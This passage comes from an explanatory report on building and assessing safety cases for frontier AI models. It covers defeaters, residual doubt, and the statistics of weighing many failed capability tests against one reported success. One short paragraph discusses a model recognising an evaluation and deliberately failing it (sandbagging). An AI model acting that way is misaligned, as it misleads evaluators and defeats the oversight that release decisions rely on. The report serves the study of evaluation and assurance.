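The method's inventors reply to these objections that developers should leave out trivial doubts, just as they leave extremely unlikely and minor hazards out of a safety case. They also say readers should focus on the doubts that remain, not on the score. On incomplete lists, they say that every safety case has this problem and that their method makes it easier to see.

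Leaving out trivial doubts excludes the memory errors Graydon raises, but two serious doubts can still differ a lot in importance. Goodenough and colleagues accepted in 2012 that the numbers should ideally reflect this. According to Graydon, they later decided that weights were not essential.

Focusing on the open doubts helps only partly. Suppose the developer in the invented example has answered one of the three doubts in the table, for a score of 1|3. If it splits the answered doubt into three smaller ones, the score rises to 3|5, although nobody has learned anything. Two doubts are still open, so a reader who looks only at those isn't misled. But if the developer splits one of the open doubts into three instead, the score becomes 1|5 and the number of open doubts rises from two to four.

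Graydon does not rule out that a count of doubts could be useful, but says nobody has shown that it is. Counting would be reasonable if most doubts were similarly important, but Graydon found no studies that tested this. It is therefore sensible to keep the list of doubts without relying on the count.

Two of the inventors have since used a different measure. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and expect authors to explain each rating. For example, code inspection and unit tests might give moderate confidence that a sorting routine has no defects, and a formal proof would raise this to high. They also treat the possibility of a missed doubt as another doubt, which needs an argument about how well people searched for doubts. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance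 Cases*, also has assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high belief".

These ratings are still subjective. But a reader can disagree with a stated reason for "moderate" more easily than with 4|6.

### Whether eliminating a doubt adds confidence

According to Diemert and colleagues, confidence in a claim increases every time someone resolves a doubt about it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) disagree in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. They hold that refuting a defeater cancels the doubt and leaves the original case "unscathed", but no better than it was before the doubt was raised. This agrees with Pollock's account of reinstatement.

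The disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what supports a claim. In Assurance 2.0, a positive argument supports the claim, and defeaters are criticisms that help people check that argument. In eliminative argumentation, eliminating doubts supports the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this approach in Assurance 2.0 with "exact" defeaters, which state the precise opposite of the claim they attack. Refuting the claim that a system is unsafe amounts to showing that it is safe, while refuting one particular reason to think it unsafe shows much less.

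Both views seem right about some cases. In the example with four blocks of code, an error was possible from the start and the test gave new information about the program, so the probability of a clean program did rise. But if the AI developer shows that a person at the security firm did the difficult part of the task, it has learned about the firm's test and nothing about its model, so leg one is only as strong as it was before the report, supported by the same 60 runs. If the developer also repeats its runs with the firm's tools and the model still fails, it has new evidence, and leg one may be stronger than it was before the report.

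An entry in the record should state how the developer eliminated the doubt, especially whether it found a flaw in the objection or learned something new about the system. When this is unclear, Bloomfield and colleagues' rule is safer, because if every eliminated doubt added confidence, a developer could strengthen its case by inventing weak objections and refuting them.

### What a usable record contains

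Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out or misclassify doubts, or fill the list with minor ones, to make a case look stronger. They designed Defeater Cards partly to make this harder. Each card is a standard form for a single doubt, based on 16 criteria they drew from earlier work.

The form has fields for what the doubt attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when it arises, which part of the system it affects and how people plan to deal with it. It also has fields for the date, version number and status, such as open, mitigated or residual. If the authors dismiss a doubt, they should record the reason so that a reviewer can check it. They should also record any remaining risk, any disagreements and what would make them reconsider the doubt.

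In the invented example, the card for the rebutting doubt would list leg one's claim as the target and the firm's message as the source. It would also include the model version the firm used and the firm's tools and expertise. The developer should list the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards as unanswered questions, because a reader could take an empty field to mean there was nothing to report. New tools or a new model version would be good reasons to reopen the card.

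Filling in every field doesn't guarantee a good record. One of Gohar and colleagues' sample cards records a valuable doubt about a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that using several sensors made detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors.

The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the problem description also mentions radar clutter, which the fix would not help with. The card also lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of a two-second limit, but does not record whether any delay was longer than two seconds. A reviewer could spot both problems quickly because the details are all in one place, which is probably the best argument for using the form.

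Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two main examples, the drone and a molecular program built from DNA. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards, and each card takes time to complete.

Settled doubts should stay in the record. Bloomfield and colleagues keep refuted defeaters as commentary for later readers who may have the same worry. They also keep defeaters that turned out to be right, even after the developer has fixed the problem. These entries can be confusing because the argument they criticise has since changed, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend also recording the original problem and how the developer solved it.

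A card also has a field for the type of doubt. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) offers seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries and uncertainty. These mostly describe where a doubt comes from, whereas rebutting, undermining and undercutting describe what it attacks. It makes sense to record both, because people can use the origin to search for similar doubts and the target to see what an answer has to show.

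Two fallacies in the taxonomy are especially relevant to the invented example. "Arguing from ignorance" means treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false, as when someone concludes that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Leg one comes close to this unless the developer can show that its tests would have revealed the ability. The developer would commit the second fallacy, "ignoring the counter-evidence", if it cited its 60 failed runs and left out the firm's report.

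The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments, found in ten papers. Its creators say that the categories overlap and could discourage people from thinking of new kinds of doubt. Its examples are about drones, and none involves a system that fails a test on purpose, so an AI developer would need to add that case.

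## Tracing how an open doubt affects the conclusion

A record of doubts shows which part of a safety case each one challenges, but anyone relying on the case also needs to know which conclusions still hold. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), safety specialist Robin Bloomfield and computer scientist John Rushby proposed a framework with rules for working this out.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the claims at each level of a safety case to guarantee the claim above them, whereas many safety cases require only strong support. Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because it has dealt with every hazard on a list. The argument works only if the list is complete, so the developer has to state this as a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the reasoning step to be sound. It needs its own support, such as evidence of how people searched for hazards. If nobody yet knows what would complete a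 step, the developer can attach a side-claim worded "something missing here" and leave it unsupported, which keeps the gap visible.

The standard for a finished case is indefeasibility, a term from the philosophy of knowledge meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) introduces the idea with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would lose that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. Similarly, a developer could be right by luck that its model is harmless, if its tests would have found no problem even in a harmful model.

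An indefeasible case can still contain doubts, as long as people have examined and accepted them. A case is not indefeasible if it may contain doubts nobody knows about, or if it contains a known doubt that nobody has dealt with.

### Statuses and how they pass upward

When someone suspects a problem, they attach a doubt to the relevant part of the argument. The doubt can be as vague at first as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates, and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a definite statement, called a defeater, for example that the justification for a certain step is inadequate. The investigators build a small argument, with its own evidence, to confirm or refute the defeater.

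Every claim in the safety case has one of three statuses: true, false or unsupported. In an ordinary step of reasoning, a claim counts as true only if all the claims directly below it, including the side-claim, are true. If any of them is unsupported, so is every claim above it, up to the top claim. An unsupported claim may well be true, but the case does not currently establish it.

Most defeaters are exploratory, which means they cast doubt on something without stating its exact opposite. As soon as someone attaches an exploratory defeater, the affected claim becomes unsupported, however good its evidence is. Confirming the defeater leaves the claim unsupported, because a sound objection to an argument does not prove its conclusion wrong. Refuting the defeater restores the status the claim would have had without it.

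An exact defeater, which states the precise opposite of a claim, has a stronger effect. Confirming it makes the claim false, and refuting it makes the claim true.

A false claim leaves the claim above it unsupported, but not necessarily false. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that concluding the higher claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, someone might argue that a house is warm because the heating is on. If the heating is off, that argument fails, but the house may still be warm because the weather is hot.

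A newly installed electric light illustrates the rules. The argument that the light is OK rests on the bulb, switch and wiring all working, plus a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. A defeater for the side-claim is that a light can work today and fail soon afterwards. This objection would be valid if any of the three parts were about to wear out. The bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has checked how long the switch and wiring will last. The defeater is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. This leaves the side-claim unsupported, and so also the conclusion that the light is OK, even though the evidence that it works today is as good as before.

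An investigation can also end without an answer. In that case, according to Barrett, Fox and colleagues, every claim from the challenged one to the top stays unsupported. A confirmed defeater has the same effect, so a reader has to check whether the defeater is open or confirmed to know what should happen next. An open defeater needs more investigation, while a confirmed one requires a change to the safety case and perhaps to the system.

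As in the swan example, a defeater can have defeaters of its own, which may attack any claim in the first defeater's supporting argument. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against answering a counter-claim by just denying it, because that only restates the original claim. A useful reply has to introduce a different concern.

### The security firm's report

In the invented example, leg one starts from the claim that the model failed in all 60 runs and concludes that it cannot complete the dangerous task. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes the first kind of claim, "something measured", from the second, "something useful". The security firm's report casts doubt only on the second claim, that the model cannot complete the task.

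Getting from one claim to the other requires a side-claim that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. The developer has not argued for this side-claim, so strictly speaking, leg one was unsupported even before the firm wrote. The developer could have avoided this by entering the side-claim as an assumption, which counts as true without further argument as long as the developer justifies making it and no defeater challenges it.

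Suppose the developer did this, and every claim in the case was true until the firm's message arrived. The developer then attaches an exploratory defeater to leg one, stating that the model completed the task in the firm's test. If this is the only doubt, the statuses are as follows.

| State of the investigation | Defeater | Leg one | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message has just arrived | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
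| The firm's logs are too incomplete to settle the matter | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The logs show that a person did the difficult part | False | True | True |
| The logs show that the model did the task by itself | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The third row is too optimistic for the actual example. The top claim would stay unsupported until the developer also dealt with the report's other two doubts, about its tools and its inference from failed tests.

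The last row seems too lenient to leg one, since a model that has completed the task can complete it. At that point the developer should replace the exploratory defeater with an exact one, "the model can complete the task", which would make leg one false. Doing this on the first day would be a mistake. When someone attaches an exact defeater to a claim, the software for Assurance 2.0 sets aside the existing argument for that claim, so the 60 runs would stop counting before anyone had checked the firm's report.

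If leg one is false, the top claim seems to be unsupported rather than false, because the release could still be safe if the safeguards work.

Leg two does not keep the top claim true here, although it would in Pollock's system. Bloomfield and colleagues decided that a claim with two alternative arguments should normally depend on both. Otherwise, the developer could complete one argument and neglect the other, and there would be little point in having two. If the developer thinks leg two is enough alone, it can rewrite the case that way, but then it has to defend that view openly.

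The rules have a more serious weakness here. Statuses only pass upward, so leg two stays true even though the firm's success also casts some doubt on the developer's tests of its safeguards. Somebody has to notice this and attach a separate defeater to leg two. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that doubt could arguably spread downward as well, and say that no rule for spreading it is beyond dispute. They want the statuses to direct people to the parts of a case that most need attention, but in this example the statuses would direct people only to leg one.

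### Refuting, changing or accepting

The developer can deal with a defeater in three ways: refute it, change the system or the safety case so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt.

Refuting the firm's report takes evidence about the firm's own test, as the previous section explained.

If the report is correct, the developer could retrain the model to remove the ability. It could also add a monitor that detects and blocks the dangerous behaviour while the model is in use, which Bloomfield and colleagues mention as a response to flaws in a system. Or it could drop leg one and rely on the safeguards, which changes the argument but not the model. Each option needs new support. After retraining, someone would have to show that the ability is gone, and the old 60 runs could not show this because they came out clean even when the model had the ability.

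A residual doubt is one that nobody can remove, but whose risk people have assessed and accepted. Once the developer accepts that risk, the rules treat the doubt as false, and the claims above it can count as true again. Acceptance is therefore easy to abuse, because it can restore the top claim even when nobody has learned anything or improved the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore allow a developer to accept a doubt only when the risk is small. For each doubt, the developer must consider how likely accepting it is to be a mistake, and what the worst consequence would be. The combined risk must be below a threshold for concern.

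### Kinds of residual doubt

A doubt that exceeds the threshold on its own is significant, and nobody may accept it as residual. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together may exceed it, so ten might be acceptable but not a hundred. A group of minor doubts is manageable if their number and combined severity stay low enough. Negligible doubts, such as warnings about programming style, are harmless even in large numbers.

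Adding up small risks is important for AI. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system can misread a scene for many different reasons. Each reason may apply very rarely, but together they could make the system fail quite often.

In the invented example, a confirmed success by the model would probably raise a significant doubt, because the task would help attackers so much. The developer might reply that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That may be true, but the conclusion would then depend mainly on leg two, and leg one would add little support.

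Bloomfield and Rushby also sort residual doubts by their source. A deductiveness doubt is that the lower claims could all be true and the claim above them still false. For example, engineers may have designed a system to survive two faults, and experience may suggest that this is enough, but three could still occur. An evidential doubt concerns a general weakness in some type of evidence. For instance, software that checks code for errors often raises false alarms, and the people who review the alarms sometimes make mistakes. Each mistake may seem trivial on its own, so it makes sense to record the weakness once for the whole case.

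The last category is interior doubt, where a step is logically valid but may not be sound in this case. Accepting the doubt may be reasonable if the only problem is an unconvincing explanation, but Bloomfield and Rushby insist on an investigation if somebody suspects that the step is wrong.

The three categories come from a simple piece of reasoning about probability. If the argument has no gaps, its logic is valid and all its premises are true, then the claim must be true. Software can check the logic, so a false claim means that at least one of the other things has gone wrong. Provided that the authors have identified all the residual doubts, this gives

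P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

The proviso is a demanding one, since the sum leaves out any doubt that nobody has thought of.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues suspect these categories do not cover everything relevant to advanced AI. They tentatively propose a fourth, contextual doubt, for uncertainties in the outside world that affect safety but that the developer cannot control. In the invented example, attackers might get much better tools after the release. This may not need a new category, because the possibility of a third fault is also an uncertainty about the environment. But the label could be a useful reminder that some doubts can grow while the model and its safety case stay the same.

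Barrett, Fox and colleagues also describe a harder problem. Nobody can test a model for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has thought of yet, so a developer may promise to monitor for them instead. In their hypothetical case, the developer would detect a new kind of attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more and take the system offline a day later. Before accepting any doubt about whether it would detect the attack in time, the developer has to estimate how much harm a missed attack could do. That estimate is hard to make because the developer chose monitoring for attacks it could not foresee.

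Assurance 2.0 offers little help with this. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "best-efforts expert review" for assessing residual risks, and admit that some consequences are very hard to work out. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that the argument depends less on predicting each harm. Until someone develops that argument, a doubt whose risk nobody can estimate shouldn't count as residual, because nobody has shown that the risk is below the threshold.

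### How other methods show an open doubt

Suppose the developer has refuted two of the three doubts the firm's report raised, and one is still open. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim is unsupported, and a reader can follow the unsupported claims down to the open doubt. But the top claim has the same status whether one doubt is open or many.

In eliminative argumentation, people also accept a claim only once they have eliminated all its defeaters, but the developer could report partial progress. A score of 2|3 for leg one would mean that two of its three known doubts have been eliminated.

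Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common diagram format for safety arguments, has a "dialectic extension" for recording challenges. Authors draw a challenge as a special arrow to a claim or to the link between two claims, and put a large X on anything a challenge has refuted. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, GSN has no separate status for unsupported claims. Under the GSN standard, how a refutation affects the rest of the argument is "a matter for expert judgement", and the authors will probably restructure the argument at that point. A reader of the developer's GSN diagram would therefore see that someone had challenged leg one, but would have to judge what this meant for the release.

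Bloomfield and colleagues think their own treatment strikes the best balance. It has an advantage for readers who look only at the top claim, because an open doubt is visible there, whereas they could miss it with GSN. But someone who wants to know how much work is left would learn more from the list of open doubts than from the word "unsupported".

### Whether a case can ever be finished

If one open doubt is enough to make the top claim unsupported, critics could keep any safety case open forever by thinking of new doubts. Rushby discusses a philosophers' example in which we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book, and conclude that Tom stole it. Unknown to us, Tom's mother says he is away and his identical twin is in the library, but she has dementia and there is no twin. If we had to find and answer her story before concluding that Tom stole the book, we would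 have to search endlessly for other such stories.

Rushby replies that a doubt counts only if it is credible and could change the decision. He expects new objections to become easier to dismiss as a case matures, because its authors will already have answered most of them or similar ones. On this view, the standard protects developers from nuisance objections. That is plausible if the authors have kept a good record, but it doesn't help much with a new result like the firm's, which the developer's earlier answers didn't cover.

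Rushby also separates doubts about the amount of evidence from doubts about whether the evidence is worth anything. Testing is always incomplete, so someone can always ask for more. He calls this kind of doubt a graduated defeater, and thinks it is enough to manage it by deciding how much testing the claim needs. A noetic defeater is a reason to think something is wrong with the whole basis of the evidence, for example that the testers used a different version of the software. The authors have to eliminate noetic defeaters.

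The distinction is less clear for AI models. "Sixty runs are too few" is a graduated doubt, and "the testers ran the wrong model" is a noetic one. A doubt about elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, could be either. It seems graduated because testers can always try a bit harder. But if their tools were so weak that the model would have failed with or without the ability, the 60 runs provide almost no evidence. The developer may not know which kind of doubt it faces until somebody succeeds with better tools.

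The hardest version of the objection concerns dangers that nobody has imagined. Rushby compares it to a debate about scientific laws. A metal bar expands in proportion to the change in temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of possible exceptions is endless. Rushby says people who write a safety case should state explicitly that their list of conditions is sufficient, and support this with evidence about how they drew it up. For a list of hazards, the evidence would cover the method they used, how carefully they applied it and how well it has worked in the past.

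This replaces an endless series of doubts with a single question about the quality of the search, which is an improvement because people can investigate it. The answer still can't rule out a missed hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a case built on a list of hazards amounts to saying that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". That is close to the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, and differs from it only in how good the search was.

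Engineers have searched for hazards in aircraft for decades, but developers of frontier AI have much less experience to draw on. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional systems, whose engineers can explain in detail how they work. They warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust an AI system after it has been built, because it may lack the structure and design that could provide them. If so, a strict assessor would leave the top claim of most frontier AI safety cases unsupported. Developers would then often have to make release decisions without meeting the standard, though this would not show that the standard is wrong.

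### Who judges which doubts are credible

Software can pass a status up through a safety case, but people have to decide whether a defeater is relevant, whether a refutation is good enough and whether a risk is small enough to accept. Rushby describes an indefeasible case as one where we cannot imagine any new information that would change our minds. Whether a case meets that standard depends a lot on who is judging it. For example, the developer's own team might sincerely fail to imagine a better set of tools that the security firm already has.

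Bloomfield and Rushby want the developer to judge the case first and assessors to make the final judgement, reviewing the case without rebuilding it. The assessors should conclude in a written "sentencing statement" that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to tell. They should also explain how they explored doubts and dealt with their own biases. If the assessors raise a defeater and the developer's informal answer does not convince them, each side can build a full argument about it.

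However, Bloomfield and Rushby allow a shortcut because a full refutation can be tedious. People who are satisfied that a defeater is wrong may write an explanation, leave the refutation incomplete and manually mark the defeater as addressed. This is sensible for trivial doubts. But if the developer could treat the firm's report this way, it could restore its top claim just by writing an explanation.

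If any outsider could attach a defeater and only that outsider could withdraw it, a competitor could block a release with a vague accusation. The security firm also has a reputation to protect, so it is not a neutral judge of its own report. It would be better to let outsiders add defeaters freely and have an assessor who gains nothing from the release decide which ones are credible, with access to both the firm's logs and the developer's tests.

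Under Bloomfield and Rushby's outline of a sentencing statement, assessors should identify what evidence could disprove the case, which would be especially useful here. If they do this before the results come in, they might write that a single success by the model without human help would disprove leg one. The developer could still question whether the firm's report was accurate, but would find it much harder to argue afterwards that one success does not matter.

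## Weighing one positive demonstration against many negative tests

In the invented example, leg one is the claim that the model cannot complete the dangerous task. One genuine success disproves this claim, but no number of failures can prove it, because the model might still succeed on the next attempt or with different tools. It would therefore be a mistake to settle the question by counting the developer's 60 failed runs against the security firm's one demonstration.

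The developer could respond by changing the claim from "the model cannot do this" to "the model rarely does this". One success refutes the first claim but not the second, and each further failure gives the second a little more support.

### What 60 clean runs show about the success rate

Suppose every run has the same chance p of success, and no run affects another. The probability that all 60 fail is then (1 − p)^60. If p were high, 60 straight failures would be very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate where a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

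(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds in no more than about 4.9% of attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation, in this case 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983. A limit of 4.9% still allows nearly one success in every 20 attempts, so the tests do not show that the model cannot succeed.

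Suppose the true rate is 0.1%. There is about a 94% chance that all 60 of the developer's runs would fail (0.999^60 ≈ 0.94). But if people made 10,000 attempts after the release, about ten would succeed. Clean tests and a true report of success can therefore easily coexist without either side having made a mistake. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 clean runs.

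The number of attempts the firm made therefore matters. If it succeeded on the first attempt, a rate of 0.1% is hard to believe, because the chance of that success would have been one in a thousand. In that case, the firm's tools probably made the model much more capable. If the firm made 20 attempts, its result hardly conflicts with the developer's. Even if the firm's 20 attempts and the developer's 60 all had the same chance of success, a lone success would fall among the firm's 20 a quarter of the time. If the firm made 2,000 attempts, the rate may be so low that almost any set of 60 runs would contain no successes.

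Any genuine success refutes leg one, but a model that succeeds at the first attempt would be far more useful to an attacker than one that rarely succeeds. A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat. At 0.1%, an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs about 1,000 attempts on average.

The 4.9% limit applies only to attempts made the way the developer made them, so it does not limit the success rate with the firm's tools. As Kaur points out, the rate that testers observe depends on the model, how they try to elicit the behaviour, how they score the answers and what kind of attacker they assume.

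### Likelihood ratios

An assessor can weigh a positive report that may be false against negative tests that may have missed something by estimating a likelihood ratio for each result. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the ability, divided by its probability if the model does not. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 10, and a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

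Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of comparison because evidence can seem to support a claim without distinguishing it from its opposite. They give the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers decide whether a test result is correct. Suppose the evidence for the oracle is that it worked well on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle could have worked just as well on the old version whether or not it is sound for the new one. Without more information, the evidence gives no support to the claim that the oracle is sound for the new version.

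The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, measured the weight of evidence e for a claim c as

log [P(e | c) / P(e | not c)].

The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. It is positive when the evidence supports the claim, negative when the evidence counts against it and zero when the evidence makes no difference. Assessors can add the weights of separate pieces of evidence instead of multiplying their ratios. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles or halves the odds.

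In the invented example, an assessor starts with a 10% chance that the model has the ability, or odds of 1 to 9. A model without the ability would always pass the developer's tests clean, and the assessor thinks a model with it would do so 30% of the time. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which lowers the odds to 1 to 30, or a 3.2% chance.

Then the firm's unverified message arrives. The assessor judges that such a message is ten times more likely if the ability is real than if it is not. The odds that the ability is real rise from 1:30 to 10:30, or 1:3, which is a 25% chance. In Good's terms, the 60 clean runs gave leg one about 1.7 bits of support and the message took away about 3.3, so the message outweighed the tests.

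The 30% figure fits a capable model that succeeds in 2% of attempts, since all 60 runs would then fail about 30% of the time. If the model succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts, the figure would be 94%. The assessor also has to include the chance that the developer's tools could never have brought the ability out. The table shows how much the answer depends on the chance that a capable model fails all 60 runs and on the strength of the report, starting from 10% each time.

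| Chance that a capable model passes clean | After the clean runs | After a report 3 times likelier if the ability is real | 10 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 25% | 77% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 23% | 50% | 91% |

The final answers run from 3.2% to 91%, so the 25% is not very reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against exact numbers here. They prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, much as DeepMind's outside reviewers did, but think that trying a range of numbers can be "very enlightening". In this table, the ability remains unlikely with a weak report and good tests, but a strong report makes it more likely than not even if the tests were good.

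The strength of a report as evidence depends largely on how often such reports are false. The ratio of 10 would be right if the firm had a 50% chance of reporting a success when the ability was real and a 5% chance when it was not. If someone checked the logs and repeated the run, the chance of a false report might fall to 0.5%. The ratio would then be 100, which could raise the assessor's estimate from 25% to 77%. If the logs instead showed that the firm had made a mistake, the estimate would return to about 3%.

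The test results and the report are not fully independent, which complicates multiplying their ratios. If the model's ability is hard to bring out, that explains the clean tests, but it also makes the firm less likely to succeed. The ratio for the report should therefore be somewhat lower than it would have been without the tests.

The assessor should also find out who else had early access. If 20 firms each had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a success, the chance of at least one false report would be about 64%. A firm that tried hard and found nothing has also produced evidence, even if it never reported this to the developer.

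### When a clean result is the stronger evidence

Kaur argues that clean tests can be worth more than sceptics think. Suppose a developer tests a model on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, to find out whether it produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single harmful output provides 2.8, so Kaur concludes that the clean result outweighs the failure.

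This is correct but easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. In this example, the clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than the single failure is.

For rarer behaviour, such as when the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a harmful output and a clean result point in opposite directions. One harmful output provides 0.63 bits in favour of the higher rate, and a clean result provides 0.38 bits in favour of the lower one. Both are weak evidence. Rarer behaviour also requires much more testing. A developer needs 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards a rate of 0.5% over 1%, and the same formula gives about 4,600 for 0.05% over 0.1%. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with these requirements and found them adequate for common harms but several orders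 of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Kaur treats the question of whether a model can do something *at all* separately. For that question, Kaur considers a reproduced success strong evidence and a series of failures almost worthless, however many runs it includes. The claim about failures seems too strong. It is true if a capable model succeeds very rarely, but a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 60 runs. Repeated failures can therefore be good evidence against a *reliable* ability, which may be the kind attackers would find most useful.

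Kaur also shows that better tests can provide far more evidence than additional ones. If a procedure brings out harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure to bring out harm provides 3.2 bits of evidence for safety. With ordinary prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, a developer would need about 4,400 clean results to match it. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, but the comparison suggests that the developer in the invented example should have put more work into its tools before running the same test 60 times.

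### Why tests miss abilities

One common reason is that testers stop the model too early. AI agents work through long tasks by producing tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and most tests limit how many an agent can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised these limits in 2026. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took up to 50 million. With a smaller budget, the testers would have recorded the tasks in that 8% as failures.

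A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task may need thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task millions. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Dangerous cyber tasks may well be long, so a fixed budget tends to cut off the runs that matter most.

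Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. AISI estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. A developer that tests a new model with the same budget as its previous one may therefore miss more of what the new model can do.

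More computing does not always help. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Hacking is a task of this kind. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, and their performance was still rising at the largest computing budgets tried.

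A test result reported without its budget is therefore hard to interpret. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, says such a score "measures the budget as much as the model". Its tests deliberately allowed only one attempt of at most five steps. That is a fair way to compare models, but failures under those conditions would be poor evidence of inability. In the invented example, the developer should report how many tokens each of its 60 runs could use and whether the model was still making progress when they ran out.

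Weak elicitation is another reason. Testers may give a model poor instructions or the wrong tools, or may not train it on the task as an attacker could. In the DeepMind tests described earlier, models did far better once the testers told them about the relevant settings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies partly on whether their elicitation matches what attackers could manage. One company promised extra training, better prompts, several agents working together and whatever tools would help the model most, but scored 75% on this point, partly because it gave few details about the resources it expected attackers to have. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much effort the promised elicitation would involve.

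A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. More runs do not solve this problem, because the model may use the same strategy every time, so the runs are not independent. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a capable model would deliberately fail all the tests. The chance that a capable model fails every test then stays at 20% or more, however many tests are run. If the assessor started with a 10% probability that the model has the ability, failed tests could never lower it below about 2.2%. Lowering it further would require a different kind of evidence, such as results from further training on the task.

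None of this shows that clean tests are usually wrong, and nobody knows how often a capable model passes a careful developer's tests. But given this evidence, 30% does seem fairly generous to a developer that has used only one set of tools and a modest budget.

### Checking a positive result

Positive results can be misleading too. A person may have helped the model, the model may have had access to the answer, or the test conditions may have been easier than real ones. Automated scoring can also count a failure as a success. To check for these problems, the developer needs the firm's complete logs, the exact model version and a description of the target.

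Human help is a matter of degree. If a person at the firm only chose between the model's suggestions, an attacker could do the same, and the model might still be dangerous. The developer should therefore ask what the person contributed and how much skill it took.

A model can get a leaked answer from its training data, if someone has published a solution, or from a file that the testers left accessible. The best check is to give the model a new version of the task that requires the same skill but has a different answer. If it fails, the original success may have been mostly recall.

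Unrealistic test conditions weaken a result only if the claim depends on those conditions being realistic. A success against a target with an old, well-known flaw is weak evidence that the model would succeed against well-maintained systems. But this success does show that the model can exploit old flaws, and not every system is well maintained.

The developer can check the success by repeating the test, but could easily read too much into a failure to reproduce it. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts with the firm's tools, there is a 36% chance that 20 new attempts would all fail. If it succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, even 60 new attempts would probably all fail. The developer would need to examine the original log before concluding that the success never happened.

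### The UK institute's hardest cyber range

A recent AISI test shows how to apply these checks to a strong positive result. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

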